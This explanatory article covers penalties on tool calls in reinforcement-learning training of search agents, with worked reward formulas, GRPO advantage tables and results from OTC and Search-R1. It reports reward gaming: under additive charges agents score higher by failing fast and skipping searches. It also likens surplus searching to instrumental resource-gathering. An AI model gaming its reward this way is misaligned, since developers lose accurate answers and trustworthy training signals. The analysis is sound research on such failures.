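# Tool-call penalties in agent training: fewer searches, more guessing?

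## How search agents are trained and charged for tool calls

A search agent is a language model that can issue search queries, read the results and search again before it answers. Without search, it has only its parametric memory, which is what it can recall from its trained weights. Using this memory takes almost no extra time or computing power, but it stops at the date of the training data and is patchy on obscure facts. Search fills these gaps, but every query takes time and computing power. *AdaSearch* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adds that needless queries expose an agent to noisy or malicious pages and risk leaking private data.

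Developers want an agent that searches only when it needs to. Before 2025 they mostly used hand-written prompts, supervised examples, or a separate classifier that sorted questions by complexity. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the first two methods. Since then, developers have done much of this with reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task, a program scores each attempt, and an update makes high-scoring behavior more likely. *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026), a survey, describes this as a primary way to teach models to balance success against tool cost. The score usually includes a penalty that grows as the agent makes more calls to a search engine, code interpreter or other tool. These penalties reduce calls, but they may also teach an agent to answer from memory when it should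 have looked something up. How often this happens, and why, is disputed.

### One question from start to finish

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) includes the full transcript of an agent working on a question that asks for the city and state where the singer behind the women's fragrance "Curious" was born.

The model first writes a line or two of reasoning about needing to find out who made the fragrance. Then it writes a query, "Curious fragrance information", between two markers. The software around the model detects the closing marker, pauses the model, sends the query to a search engine and pastes the top passages into the text. The passages name Britney Spears. The model reasons again and searches for her birthplace, which the results give as McComb, Mississippi. It then runs a third search, on the location of McComb, before giving the right answer. Jin and colleagues interpret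 the third search as self-verification, but whoever pays for the searches could fairly call it waste, since the model had already found the answer.

Given the same question, a model trained similarly but without a search engine wrote that the singer was Beyoncé and answered "Houston".

Four terms cover most of what can go right or wrong here. Over-search means calling the tool for something the model could have answered correctly from memory, such as the capital of France. *SAAS* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the word more broadly, to include searches made after the evidence is already sufficient, like the one about McComb's location. Under-search means answering from memory when memory is wrong and a search was available. The Beyoncé answer would be under-search if that model had had a search engine. Abstention is saying "I don't know" instead of answering, which would have been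 the accurate reply from a model with no search tool and no memory of the perfume. A confident wrong answer is a false answer stated with no sign of doubt, such as "Houston".

Agents that search too little often give confident wrong answers, but an agent can also give one after searching. In another Search-R1 transcript, the agent was asked who directed a film starring Steve Cochran and the actor who played the sheriff in *Bonanza*. It searched four times, found nothing relevant, and answered "Sam Peckinpah". The correct answer was Louis King.

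### Training on the answer alone

Search-R1 is the standard recipe for building such an agent, and it is short. The prompt tells the model to reason first, lets it call the search engine when it lacks some knowledge, and adds: "You can search as many times as you want." (The software in fact caps the calls, at four by default.) When the model has answered, a program compares the answer with a reference. The reward is

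$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the answer matches the reference} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This is an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the final answer is right. An answer counts as right if it is an exact match (EM), meaning that the model's answer and the reference answer are identical after normalization. The quality of the search queries does not directly affect the reward. Training also excludes the retrieved passages from the updates, which act only on text the model wrote. When the passages are included, the average score of a 7-billion-parameter model across seven question sets falls from 43.1% to 34.3%. The same model scored 27.6% when Jin and colleagues trained it without a search engine.

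The recipe is still in use. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) adopts it directly, and the training prompt in *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) keeps the line allowing unlimited searches almost word for word.

Something still has to turn rewards into changes in the model. Search-R1's default is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an algorithm that trains a second network to estimate how well an attempt ought to score. Much of the work on tool charges uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) instead, which drops the second network and compares attempts with one another. The model makes a small group of attempts at one question, five in Search-R1's GRPO runs, and each attempt receives an advantage:

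$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$ and $G$ is the number of attempts in the group. Training makes the text of an attempt more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative, with a larger change when the advantage is further from zero.

Suppose the model makes five attempts at the "Curious" question. In two it searches twice and answers McComb, in one it searches three times and answers McComb, and in two it answers Houston without searching. The rewards are 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of about 0.49. Each right attempt gets an advantage of +0.82 and each wrong one gets −1.22. The attempt with the unnecessary third search gets the same advantage as the two right attempts without it. If all five attempts had been right, every advantage would have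 been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the question.

### Why the calls pile up

If a model answers correctly with probability $p_s$ when it searches and $p_m$ when it relies on memory, these are also its expected rewards under an outcome reward. Training therefore favors searching wherever $p_s$ is larger than $p_m$. Where the two are equal, as on a question the model can already answer, the reward favors neither option, so a habit of searching formed on hard questions can carry over without lowering the expected reward. *Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Model to Act Efficiently* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) attributes the excess calls to the lack of a penalty for them.

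An experiment supports the first half of that account. In *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*, Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025) trained one agent with a fake search engine that returned random passages, and it quickly learned to stop searching. Another agent, trained with a weak keyword-matching engine, searched more as training went on, apparently to make up for poor results. Agents trained this way learn to search for as long as doing so increases their reward.

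Searching raises an agent's reward a lot when the search engine works. Tang and colleagues trained an agent on outcome reward alone, and by step 50 it almost never answered without searching. Meanwhile, the share of searches made after the agent already had enough evidence kept rising, to about half.

In the AdaSearch work, Lin and colleagues ran the released Search-R1 model on the standard test questions, and it searched on every one. When the same model had to answer from memory alone, it got 27.6% of the questions right, so by this measure searching was unnecessary on more than a quarter of them. The measure is rough, because exact match on a single memory-only answer credits lucky guesses and rejects right answers that are worded differently. The recipe also doesn't always produce an agent that searches every time. When Tang and colleagues tested Search-R1 on an instruction-tuned version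 of the same base model, it searched on 82.8% of the questions it could have answered from memory.

More calls are not always wasteful. In *Learning to Use Tools* (2026), a study of arithmetic puzzles with executable tools, reinforcement learning raised the average from below one call per attempt to about one, and accuracy rose with it. The result was far worse in chemistry, where *One Policy Is Enough* (2026) tested a reward for correct tool calls with no penalty for extra ones. The agent made 18.33 calls per question when 3.15 would have been enough, half of them repeats, and in 97% of attempts it used up its budget without answering. Unlike Search-R1's reward, this one rewarded calls directly. An agent rewarded only for its final answer gains nothing by using up its budget without giving one.

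In writing on AI risk, instrumental convergence is the claim that most goals give an agent reason to gather resources, access and information, because these are useful for almost anything. A search agent trained with outcome reward looks like a small and tame case. Information helps it and searching carries no penalty, so it learns to gather more than the task requires. A penalty on tool calls seems a natural counterweight, because each call then reduces the agent's reward. It is harder to say whether surplus Wikipedia queries amount to an acquisitive drive, a tendency to gather more than the task needs.

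### The forms a charge can take

Let $c$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, let $m$ be the number of calls, and let $\lambda$ be the price of one call. The simplest charge subtracts the bill from the reward, whatever the answer:

$$R = c - \lambda m$$

A second design multiplies the reward by a factor $g(m)$ that shrinks as calls increase:

$$R = c \cdot g(m)$$

In MMSearch-R1, an agent that handles images as well as text, the factor is 0.9 if the agent calls any tool and 1 if it calls none, according to *ProMMSearchAgent* (2026). Wang and colleagues use a smoother curve in their method, OTC.

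A correctness-gated charge applies only when the final answer is right:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 - \lambda m & \text{if the answer is right} \\ 0 & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

Lin and colleagues train one of their AdaSearch comparison models this way, with $\lambda = 0.05$. Algebraically, this is the multiplied form with a straight line for $g$. Any multiplied charge is also gated, since zero times anything is zero, so the two forms differ mostly in how a developer wrote the code.

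The last form charges only for calls above $m_{\min}$, the fewest known to work:

$$R = c \cdot \left(1 - \lambda \max(0,\ m - m_{\min})\right)$$

Tang and colleagues use a version of this for questions that need a search, estimating $m_{\min}$ as the fewest searches in any correct attempt from the same group. They penalize every search on questions the model can reliably answer from memory.

The table gives the score under each form for three attempts at the "Curious" question, where at least two searches are needed and $\lambda = 0.05$.

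| Form of charge | Right, three searches | Wrong, three searches | Wrong, no search |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Subtracted | 0.85 | −0.15 | 0 |
| Multiplied (0.9 for any call) | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Correctness-gated | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |
| Above the fewest calls | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

Only the subtracted charge scores the two wrong attempts differently, and it favors the wrong one, since an agent that is going to fail anyway scores higher by failing at once. When Wang and colleagues added their tool term to the reward instead of multiplying, the model learned to raise its score by making fewer calls without getting the answer right. Gating removes that incentive but still rewards a right answer from memory more than the same answer after a search, as a charge is meant to. The argument about guessing starts from this difference in reward. *ProMMSearchAgent* warns that penalties of the MMSearch-R1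 kind can leave a "tool-shy" model that searches too little on questions that call for it.

Penalizing only the calls beyond the fewest a question needs requires an estimate of that minimum. *SAAS* and OTC both estimate it from the model's own attempts, and *CARE-PO* (2026) objects that OTC's estimate drifts as the model changes. One lucky guess in a group of attempts could also lower the estimate to zero, making every search on that question count as excess. *RetroAgent* (2026), which plans routes for synthesizing molecules, avoids the estimate by fixing an allowance in advance. The first 20 calls carry no penalty, and each later call adds a penalty of 0.02, up to a total of 0.3. The penalty applies only when the agent completes a route. The drawback is that an easy task gets the same allowance as a hard one.

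GRPO complicates this because it divides by the spread of the group's scores. For the five attempts at the "Curious" question, a gated charge of 0.05 per search gives advantages of +0.85 for the right attempts with two searches, +0.74 for the one with three, and −1.22 for the wrong ones. Correctness still matters far more than the number of searches. But suppose all five attempts at an easy question are right, four of them with one search and one with none. The rewards are 0.95 four times and 1 once. Dividing by this tiny spread magnifies the difference, so the attempt without a search gets an advantage of +2 and the other four get −0.5 each. Doubling or halving $\lambda$ doesn't change these advantages, because it cancels out of the fraction. On questions the agent always gets right, even a very small charge therefore supplies the entire training signal.

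Tied scores cause the opposite problem, because the model learns nothing from a group of answers that all score the same. With a penalty of 0.5 per search, for example, a right answer after two searches scores zero, the same as a wrong guess made without searching. *CARE-PO* lists this among the known hazards of efficiency rewards, which can equalize the scores in a group and leave GRPO with no gradient.

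Some developers want agents to make more calls. *LexiHorizon* (2026), a method for long and difficult searches, replaces the penalty with a bonus for each call, worth 0.5% of the accuracy reward and capped at 30 calls. A wrong answer earns no bonus, so the agent gains nothing by adding calls to a failed search. The reason for the bonus is that a keyword-sensitive search engine may need several phrasings of a query before it returns the right document, and an agent that gives up early will never find it.

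## The case that charging for calls removes waste

Most developers who penalize tool calls think they are cutting waste. Wang and colleagues, who introduced OTC, make the fullest argument for this. They assume that for each question and each model, some minimum number of tool calls is enough to get the answer right. A large model may need no searches on a question where a small one needs two. The same model may need none for the capital of France and three for an obscure film. On this assumption, any call beyond the minimum is waste, so training should give the highest reward to the right answer that took the fewest calls.

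Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, treat the matter as one of price. If $p_s$ is the chance of a right answer with the tool and $p_m$ the chance from memory, one call at price $\lambda$ is worth making when

$$p_s - p_m > \lambda$$

Without a penalty, any gain justifies a call, so calling too much is a reasonable way for a model to maximize its reward. With a penalty of 0.05 per call, a call has to raise the chance of success by at least five percentage points to be worth making.

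### What a surplus call costs

The first cost of searching is money. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) measures it in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Based on typical prices, it counts each search as 500 written tokens and each token read as a quarter of a written token. Across nine models, allowing search doubled the average cost of a correct response, from 382 tokens to 765. The paper also tests o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, with a search limit raised in steps from zero to 19. Accuracy jumped with the first search and leveled off at about seven, but the cost kept rising. With OpenAI's deep-research version of o4-mini, a correct response cost about 38,900 tokens, 221 times as much as with GPT-4o-mini without search.

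Searching also takes time. Arora and Zanette (2025) argue in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* that long chains of reasoning keep users waiting and may make answers so expensive to produce that a company has to sell them at a loss. The same argument applies to tool calls. Searches also slow training, since reinforcement learning runs many attempts at each question.

Searching can also add noise. Half of the questions in the test by Xie and colleagues had no answer, such as how many eggs tigers lay. Search can't help with that question, and the passages it returns give the model material for a false answer. With search available, models correctly declined to answer 47.7% of these questions, down from 54.7% without it. In *Toward Effective Tool-Integrated Reasoning via Self-Evolved Preference Learning*, Chen, Dong and Dou (2026) name overthinking after a tool result as a common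 fault of tool-using models, alongside calling tools too often and too little.

In the same experiments, search raised accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, so these findings don't justify less searching across the board. A penalty is worthwhile only if it removes the calls that add nothing and leaves the rest.

### The offloading argument

In "Acting Less is Reasoning More", Wang and colleagues say they think surplus calls also hold back a model's own reasoning. They borrow the term "cognitive offloading" from psychology, where it means using an outside aid, such as a written list, to spare mental effort. When tools are free, a model hands over thinking it could do itself. Reinforcement learning strengthens only what the model does, so the abilities it doesn't use don't develop. If they are right, charging for calls makes the model practice reasoning as well as saving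 money.

Their main evidence is that the problem gets worse as models get larger. Without a charge, the 3-billion-parameter agent made 1.7 searches per question on one standard question set and the 7-billion-parameter agent made 3.3, even though larger models generally remember more. On a second set, the larger agent averaged 3.7 searches out of a maximum of four. An agent that decided whether to search based on each question would be unlikely to average so close to the limit. But some of the extra searches may reflect skill. The larger agent also got more answers right, and Jin and colleagues, who saw larger models gain more from search training, concluded that larger models are better at learning how to search.

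Other results are consistent with the offloading explanation but don't settle it. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* (2025), agents that reasoned at length and made fewer tool calls outperformed agents that called tools quickly and often. More than 70% of the first group's calls succeeded. But these were different agents, and the better reasoners may have needed fewer calls. *AdaTIR* (2026) offers more direct support, because a model trained with a penalty on tool calls did better on mathematics even when it had no tools.

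The argument seems much stronger for code than for search. A model can learn to do in text some of the arithmetic it used to send to a code interpreter, but reasoning can't recover a singer's birthplace that isn't in its weights. A penalty on searches can do little more than push a model to use what it already knows and combine facts more carefully. The abstract of the later NeurIPS version, *Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Language Model to Act Efficiently*, is more cautious about how calling affects reasoning. In the earlier abstract, excessive calling hinders the development of internal reasoning, while in the later one, calling "may also shift reliance toward external tools".

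### The OTC reward, step by step

The reward multiplies a score for correctness by a score for thrift:

$$R = \alpha \cdot r_{\text{tool}} \cdot r_{\text{correct}}$$

Here $r_{\text{correct}}$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\alpha$ is a scaling constant, which Wang and colleagues set to 1.

The thrift score needs an estimate of $n, the smallest number of calls sufficient to answer a question. In the GRPO version, the estimate is the fewest calls used by any correct attempt in the question's group. The training program keeps this estimate when it returns to the same question, and lowers it whenever a correct attempt uses fewer calls.

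The program then compares $m$, the calls an attempt actually made, with $n$. After some simplification, the formula is

$$r_{\text{tool}} = \begin{cases} \cos\left(\dfrac{m\pi}{2m + c}\right) & \text{if } n = 0 \\[2ex] \sin\left(\dfrac{m\pi}{m + n}\right) & \text{if } n > 0 \end{cases}$$

The constant $c$ sets how fast the score falls, and a larger $c$ is more lenient. For search agents it is 4, the same as the cap on calls. Take a question that the model can answer from memory, so that $n$ is 0. An attempt with two searches gives an angle of $2\pi/8$, or 45 degrees, whose cosine is 0.71. The other entries follow in the same way:

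| Calls made in a right attempt | Smallest number is 0 | Smallest number is 1 | Smallest number is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | – | – |
| 1 | 0.87 | 1 | – |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.87 |

Since a wrong answer scores zero, a right answer after four needless searches still beats it.

The dashes mark combinations that can't occur. The sine term doesn't guard against searching too little. The formula lowers the score of an attempt that makes fewer calls than $n$, but a right attempt with fewer calls immediately becomes the new minimum, and a wrong attempt scores zero anyway. The estimate can only go down, so a lucky guess has a permanent effect. If one attempt at the "Curious" question produces McComb from memory, a right answer after two searches scores 0.71 from then on instead of 1.

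The PPO version is cruder. PPO doesn't generate a group of attempts to compare, so it always uses the cosine, as if every question could be answered without searching. A necessary search therefore gets the same 13% penalty as a needless one.

The additive version that Wang and colleagues tried taught the model to save calls without getting answers right, because it gave wrong answers more credit for using fewer calls. With the same scores as above, a wrong answer after four searches gets 0 + 0.5, while a wrong answer after none gets 0 + 1, twice as much. Similarly, penalizing long reasoning only in correct answers can make training more stable, according to *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026), though nobody had fully explained why.

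### The proof that accuracy survives

Wang and colleagues support multiplication with a theoretical argument from Arora and Zanette. They assume that every question has at least one right response the model could write, and that training can give the model any set of probabilities over its responses. Since only right responses earn a reward, the best possible model always answers correctly, as it would without a penalty on tool calls, and it chooses the right response that uses the fewest calls.

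Arora and Zanette describe their setup as highly simplified, and the proof leaves out the main difficulty for search agents, which is that they don't know which string is right. Any model can write "McComb, Mississippi" without searching, but real agents search to find out whether that is the right string. A model that could learn to put all its probability on the right string for every question would never need a search engine.

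When Arora and Zanette tested their length penalty on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, a light penalty shortened its answers to competition mathematics problems by 30% and lowered accuracy by one point. Heavier penalties lowered accuracy further. When they also tried GRPO's usual step of dividing by the spread of the group's scores, answers shortened too quickly and accuracy dropped sharply, so they left the step out.

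### What happened to calls and accuracy

For the search experiments, Wang and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba, on two question sets. Natural Questions contains questions people typed into Google, and HotpotQA contains questions that require combining several facts. The baseline was their own rerun of Search-R1, trained with PPO and without a tool-call penalty. The table also includes scores, copied from Jin and colleagues, for an untrained model that always receives the results of one search.

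| Agent | Natural Questions, EM | Searches | HotpotQA, EM | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, untrained, one fixed search | 0.348 | 1 | 0.255 | 1 |
| 3B, PPO, no charge | 0.403 | 1.74 | 0.279 | 1.72 |
| 3B, OTC with PPO | 0.355 | 1.01 | 0.260 | 1.03 |
| 3B, OTC with GRPO | 0.444 | 1.01 | 0.365 | 1.39 |
| 7B, untrained, one fixed search | 0.349 | 1 | 0.299 | 1 |
| 7B, PPO, no charge | 0.449 | 3.28 | 0.380 | 3.74 |
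| 7B, OTC with PPO | 0.446 | 1.04 | 0.383 | 1.46 |
| 7B, OTC with GRPO | 0.444 | 0.99 | 0.366 | 1.01 |

The 7B result with PPO is the best evidence for this view. On Natural Questions, searches fell 68%, from 3.28 to 1.04 per question, while EM barely changed, from 0.449 to 0.446. The removed searches had apparently added little or nothing. On HotpotQA, EM rose slightly.

With the 3B model, the same method lowered exact match (EM) on Natural Questions from 0.403 to 0.355, which is hardly better than the untrained model with one fixed search. The penalty erased most of the gain from reinforcement learning. *Toward Efficient Agents* therefore overstates the result when it summarizes OTC as reducing redundant calls "without sacrificing answer correctness". The NeurIPS abstract claims comparable accuracy "especially for the larger models".

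With GRPO, the 3B agent's score instead rose from about 0.40 to 0.444, with fewer searches. If the charge caused this, then searching less made the agent more accurate, as the offloading argument predicts. Another possible explanation is that the charge kept attempts short and so postponed a collapse in training. Jin and colleagues found that GRPO runs without a charge tend to collapse after many steps. Their 3B run with GRPO and no charge scored 0.421, so the gain is also smaller when measured against their baseline.

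The choice of baseline also matters for 7B models. The published Search-R1 scores with PPO are 0.480 on Natural Questions and 0.433 on HotpotQA, compared with 0.449 and 0.380 in the rerun. The rerun is the fairer comparison, because Wang and colleagues used different settings from the original. Still, a baseline that falls short of its published score makes a penalty look less harmful to accuracy than it may be. On the instruction-tuned 7B model, by contrast, OTC with GRPO scored 0.429 and 0.386, the same scores that Jin and colleagues published for the version without a penalty.

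One of the smaller experiments is a reason to treat all these differences with caution. When Wang and colleagues doubled $\alpha$ in the 7B runs, EM on Natural Questions fell from 0.446 to 0.354, and searches rose from 1.04 to 1.57. Yet $\alpha$ only multiplies the reward, so it doesn't change how attempts rank. Wang and colleagues think larger rewards made training less steady because a single call then caused bigger swings. If a change of scale alone can lower EM by nine points, we can learn very little from a difference of 0.3 points between two runs.

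### Right answers per call

Wang and colleagues propose to judge agents by tool productivity, which is the number of right answers divided by the number of tool calls:

$$\text{TP} = \frac{\text{right answers}}{\text{tool calls}}$$

For the 7B agent trained with PPO, it rose from 0.136 to 0.429 on Natural Questions. This 215% increase is one of the paper's headline figures.

However, productivity rises whenever calls fall by a larger proportion than right answers do. At 3B with PPO, the baseline made 1,738 searches and got 403 answers right per 1,000 questions. The agent trained with the penalty made 1,010 searches and got 355 right. Its productivity was 51% higher, but it got 48 fewer answers right, which means it saved about 15 searches for each right answer lost. At 7B, the penalty saved roughly 750 searches per right answer lost. Most developers would accept the 7B tradeoff and many would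 refuse the 3B one, but both count as large improvements in productivity.

At the extreme, the measure rewards a model for hardly searching. A 7B model trained without a search engine gets 27% of Natural Questions right. If it searched on one question in ten and learned nothing from those searches, its productivity would be 2.7, six times the best figure for OTC.

Another limit of EM is that it shows only the balance between answers gained and answers lost. Wang and colleagues counted both for the 7B agent with GRPO. On 10.7% of all Natural Questions items, the PPO baseline was right and the charged agent was wrong, and on 7.3% the reverse was true. So the charged agent lost more than a fifth of the answers that the baseline had right, but made up for most of them on other questions. Any two training runs will disagree on some questions, so the charge can't account for all of these differences.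 The net loss of 3.4 points is puzzling, though, because the EM scores differ by only 0.5. It is closer to the 3.6-point gap between the charged agent and the published Search-R1 score.

Wang and colleagues also replaced the line in Search-R1's prompt that allows unlimited searches with "You need to make every search call count and gain helpful results." They call the change slight, but it asks for the same behavior that the penalty is supposed to produce. Such an instruction can have a large effect without any training. *When Tools Get in the Way* (Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on easy questions and found that the share of right answers fell from 98.2% to 63.5% when an irrelevant tool was available. Adding one sentence about the tool's scope raised the share by as much as 45.6 points for one model, though models then also used tools less where they needed them.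 Running OTC's prompt without its reward would show how much of the reduction in calls came from the wording.

### The same idea with a code interpreter

Zeng and colleagues ran a cleaner test in mathematics. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to solve problems with a code interpreter, and its calls rose from 2.2 to 6.8 per problem under an outcome reward. They then continued training with a penalty of 0.05 per call, applied only to right answers. In the final tests, average calls fell by 67%, from 5.1 to 1.7, and average accuracy fell by 1.1 points. For a 32-billion-parameter model, calls fell by 61% and accuracy rose by less than a point.

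The individual test results are more informative than the 7B average. On grade-school problems, calls fell from 2.2 to 0.3 and accuracy stayed at 92%, so nearly all of those calls had been waste. On a set of competition problems from 2024, calls fell from 4.5 to 2.3 and accuracy fell from 40.0% to 35.8%. On the 2025 set, calls fell from 8.6 to 2.5 and accuracy rose by almost a point. Each competition set has only 30 problems, so the 2024 loss is little more than one problem. *Act Wisely* (Yan, 2026) reports even larger cuts in calls, along with higher accuracy, for Metis, a model that works with images and is trained with the HDPO method.

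Zeng and colleagues go further and argue that needless calls make answers worse. On grade-school problems that a model solved at least half the time without tools, six leading models averaged 93.2% without the interpreter and 86.4% with it. Some of that drop is an artifact of selecting problems on which a model did well without tools, because some of those successes were lucky and would not be repeated on a second try. Zeng and colleagues also warn that their findings may not carry over to search engines.

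Cutting wasted searches depends on the agent being able to tell which questions it can answer from memory. Untrained models are bad at acting on this distinction. The six leading models made 0.53 calls per easy problem and 0.58 per hard one, and Wu (2026) found in *To Call or Not to Call* that models often misjudge when they need a tool. But their internal states do seem to contain the information. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), a simple linear readout of those states detected whether a tool was necessary, even in models that failed when asked to reason about it first. Training with a charge could in principle teach an agent to act on that signal.

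It isn't clear that OTC's agents learned to search only when they needed to. An agent that skipped the search on questions it could already answer, and searched twice when a question combined two unfamiliar facts, should average noticeably different numbers of searches on Natural Questions and HotpotQA. The 7B agent trained with GRPO averaged 0.99 searches per question on Natural Questions and 1.01 on HotpotQA. Averages can hide differences between questions, but these suggest that the agent learned to search once regardless of the question.

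## The case that a charge on calls pays for guessing

Critics of tool-call penalties agree that they reduce calls, but worry that agents will drop calls they need. Lin and colleagues argue in the AdaSearch work that a reward based on call counts leaves credit ambiguous. Necessary and unnecessary searches carry the same penalty, so an agent can raise its score by skipping both. In *HiPRAG*, a training method in which a second model checks each step of the agent's work, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) warn that a penalized agent may learn to avoid searching altogether, and that a simple penalty can suppress retrieval so much that the agent does badly on questions that depend on outside knowledge.

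Neither paper works out how large the effect should be. The arithmetic is short, and it gives some support to both sides.

### When a guess beats a search

As before, $p_m$ is the chance of a right answer from memory, $p_s$ is the chance after one search, and $\lambda$ is the price of a call. An agent that maximizes its expected reward searches when

$$\begin{aligned} \text{no charge:} \quad & p_s > p_m \\ \text{gated charge:} \quad & p_s(1-\lambda) > p_m \\ \text{subtracted charge:} \quad & p_s - \lambda > p_m \end{aligned}$$

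Suppose a search gives the right answer 60% of the time and the charge per call is 0.1. The expected reward for searching is then 0.60 without a charge, 0.54 with a gated charge and 0.50 with a subtracted one. The expected reward for answering from memory is $p_m$ in all three cases.

| Chance of being right from memory | No charge | Gated | Subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | search | search | search |
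| 0.52 | search | search | memory |
| 0.57 | search | memory | memory |
| 0.65 | memory | memory | memory |

With the gated charge, the agent switches from searching to answering from memory on questions where its memory is right between 54% and 60% of the time. It saves one search on each of these questions and loses at most six points of accuracy. The subtracted charge widens the range to between 50% and 60%, and the agent loses up to ten points.

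The gap between the two designs widens on hard questions. If a search succeeds only 8% of the time and the model has no idea of the answer, the subtracted charge gives searching an expected reward of −0.02, so the agent does better by guessing. Under the gated charge, the same search has an expected reward of 0.072. The main reply to the critics is that gating still gives an agent reason to search when it doesn't know the answer, because a wrong guess earns nothing.

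The reply is correct, but it doesn't cover questions the agent knows something about. Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a VLM Look?*, prove that even a subtracted charge can rank every right answer above every wrong one, provided that the maximum total charge is below 1. Their agent, which answers questions about images by cropping and enlarging them, loses 0.05 for each wasted crop and can make at most six. A right answer therefore scores at least 0.7, and a wrong answer never scores above zero. But an agent must choose between guessing and calling the tool without knowing whether either will produce a right answer. In the third row of the table, guessing has the higher expected score under a gated charge, because 0.57 × 1 is more than 0.6 × 0.9.

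Questions that need several searches are more exposed. With $k$ searches, the gated condition becomes

$$p_s(1-k\lambda) > p_m$$

With a penalty of 0.1 per call, four searches that succeed 60% of the time earn an expected reward of only 0.36, so guessing earns more than searching on every question where memory is right between 36% and 60% of the time. Models usually remember less about questions that need this many searches, which limits how many fall into that range.

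Gating also leaves much of the waste unpenalized, since a failed attempt scores zero whether it made one call or twenty. In *CARE-PO*, which trains agents on long research tasks, 58.5% of the calls saved by the more economical 9-billion-parameter agent came from attempts that had run into the limit of 20 calls. Almost all of the untrained model's attempts that reached the limit ended in a wrong answer. A simple gated charge has no direct effect on such attempts because it applies only to those that succeed.

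### A limit on the damage

How much accuracy can a gated charge cost? For an agent that has fully adapted to the charge, there is a simple upper limit.

Let $\text{Acc}$ be the share of questions an agent gets right. Let $B$ be the number of calls it makes on right answers, averaged over all questions, with wrong answers counting as zero. Its average reward under a gated linear charge is then $\text{Acc} - \lambda B$. Use the subscript 0 for the agent trained without a charge and $\lambda$ for the agent that is optimal with one. By definition, no available agent scores higher under the charge than the optimal one, so

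$$\text{Acc}_\lambda - \lambda B_\lambda \;\ge\; \text{Acc}_0 - \lambda B_0$$

Rearranging gives

$$\text{Acc}_0 - \text{Acc}_\lambda \;\le\; \lambda\,(B_0 - B_\lambda) \;\le\; \lambda B_0$$

The loss in accuracy is therefore at most the charge per call times the average number of calls the uncharged agent made on right answers. Suppose that agent gets 60% of questions right and makes two searches on each of those. Then $B_0$ is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, and a charge of 0.05 can lower accuracy by at most six percentage points. The middle expression is tighter and perhaps more useful. With a charge of 0.05, an optimal agent gives up at most one right answer for every 20 calls it saves on right answers.

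The same argument works for any charge that multiplies the reward, with $\lambda m$ replaced by the fraction of the reward that the charge removes. If any tool use multiplies the reward by 0.9, an optimal agent can lose at most a tenth of the uncharged agent's right answers. The limit is much looser for OTC, which halves the reward after four searches on a question that it treats as needing none, so an optimal agent could in principle lose half of those answers.

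The limit depends on several assumptions:

- The agent faces the same mix of questions in training and in use.
- The reward and the final test judge answers in the same way.
- Training finds the best policy open to the model, and the uncharged agent's behavior is one of the options.

The model doesn't have to know how good its memory is. If it couldn't tell one question from another, it would usually do best to keep searching. Lin and colleagues trained two 3-billion-parameter models, each with and without a search engine, and tested them on seven question sets. Even after a deduction of 0.05 for each of three searches, the most their software allows, searching is worth more than memory on all seven sets for both models.

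A loss above the limit must therefore have some other cause. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, one agent trained with a penalty of 0.05 per search scored 4.9 points lower than its counterpart trained without the penalty. That loss is within the limit only if the agent trained without the penalty averaged at least about 2.6 searches on the questions it got right.

The most likely other cause is that the agent misjudges its own memory. If it acts as if its memory is right 57% of the time when it is right only 30% of the time, it guesses under the gated charge in the table and gives up 30 points on that question instead of three. This mistake matters less without a charge, because the agent can search every time and rarely do worse for it, so it doesn't need to know how reliable its memory is.

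Imperfect training could also increase guessing, if the agent learns the easy rule "search less" before it learns when to search. So could a difference between training and test questions. An agent that sees the same training questions several times may memorize their answers, learn that it can safely skip the search, and keep skipping it on questions it has never seen. Some of any measured gap is also noise between training runs.

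### What GRPO does to the price

The inequalities above assume that training depends on the expected reward. GRPO uses the advantage instead, and dividing by the spread of the group's rewards changes the effective penalty for a call by very different amounts on different questions.

For example, suppose two groups of eight attempts are under a gated charge. In the first, all eight are right, two without a search and six with one. In the second, one is a correct guess, four are right after one search, and three are wrong.

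| Group | Attempt | Advantage at $\lambda = 0.1$ | Advantage at $\lambda = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All right | Right, no search | +1.73 | +1.73 |
| All right | Right, one search | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Mixed | Right, no search | +0.95 | +0.86 |
| Mixed | Right, one search | +0.73 | +0.75 |
| Mixed | Wrong | −1.29 | −1.29 |

In the mixed group, correctness dominates. A right answer after a search stands about two units above a wrong one, while skipping the search adds only 0.22, or 0.11 if the price is halved. In the group where every answer is right, skipping the search is worth 2.31 at either price, because the price cancels out, as it did in the earlier group of five. Peng and colleagues prove the general version for attempts that are all right and earn no bonus:

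$$A_i = -\frac{m_i - \bar m}{\text{std}(m)}$$

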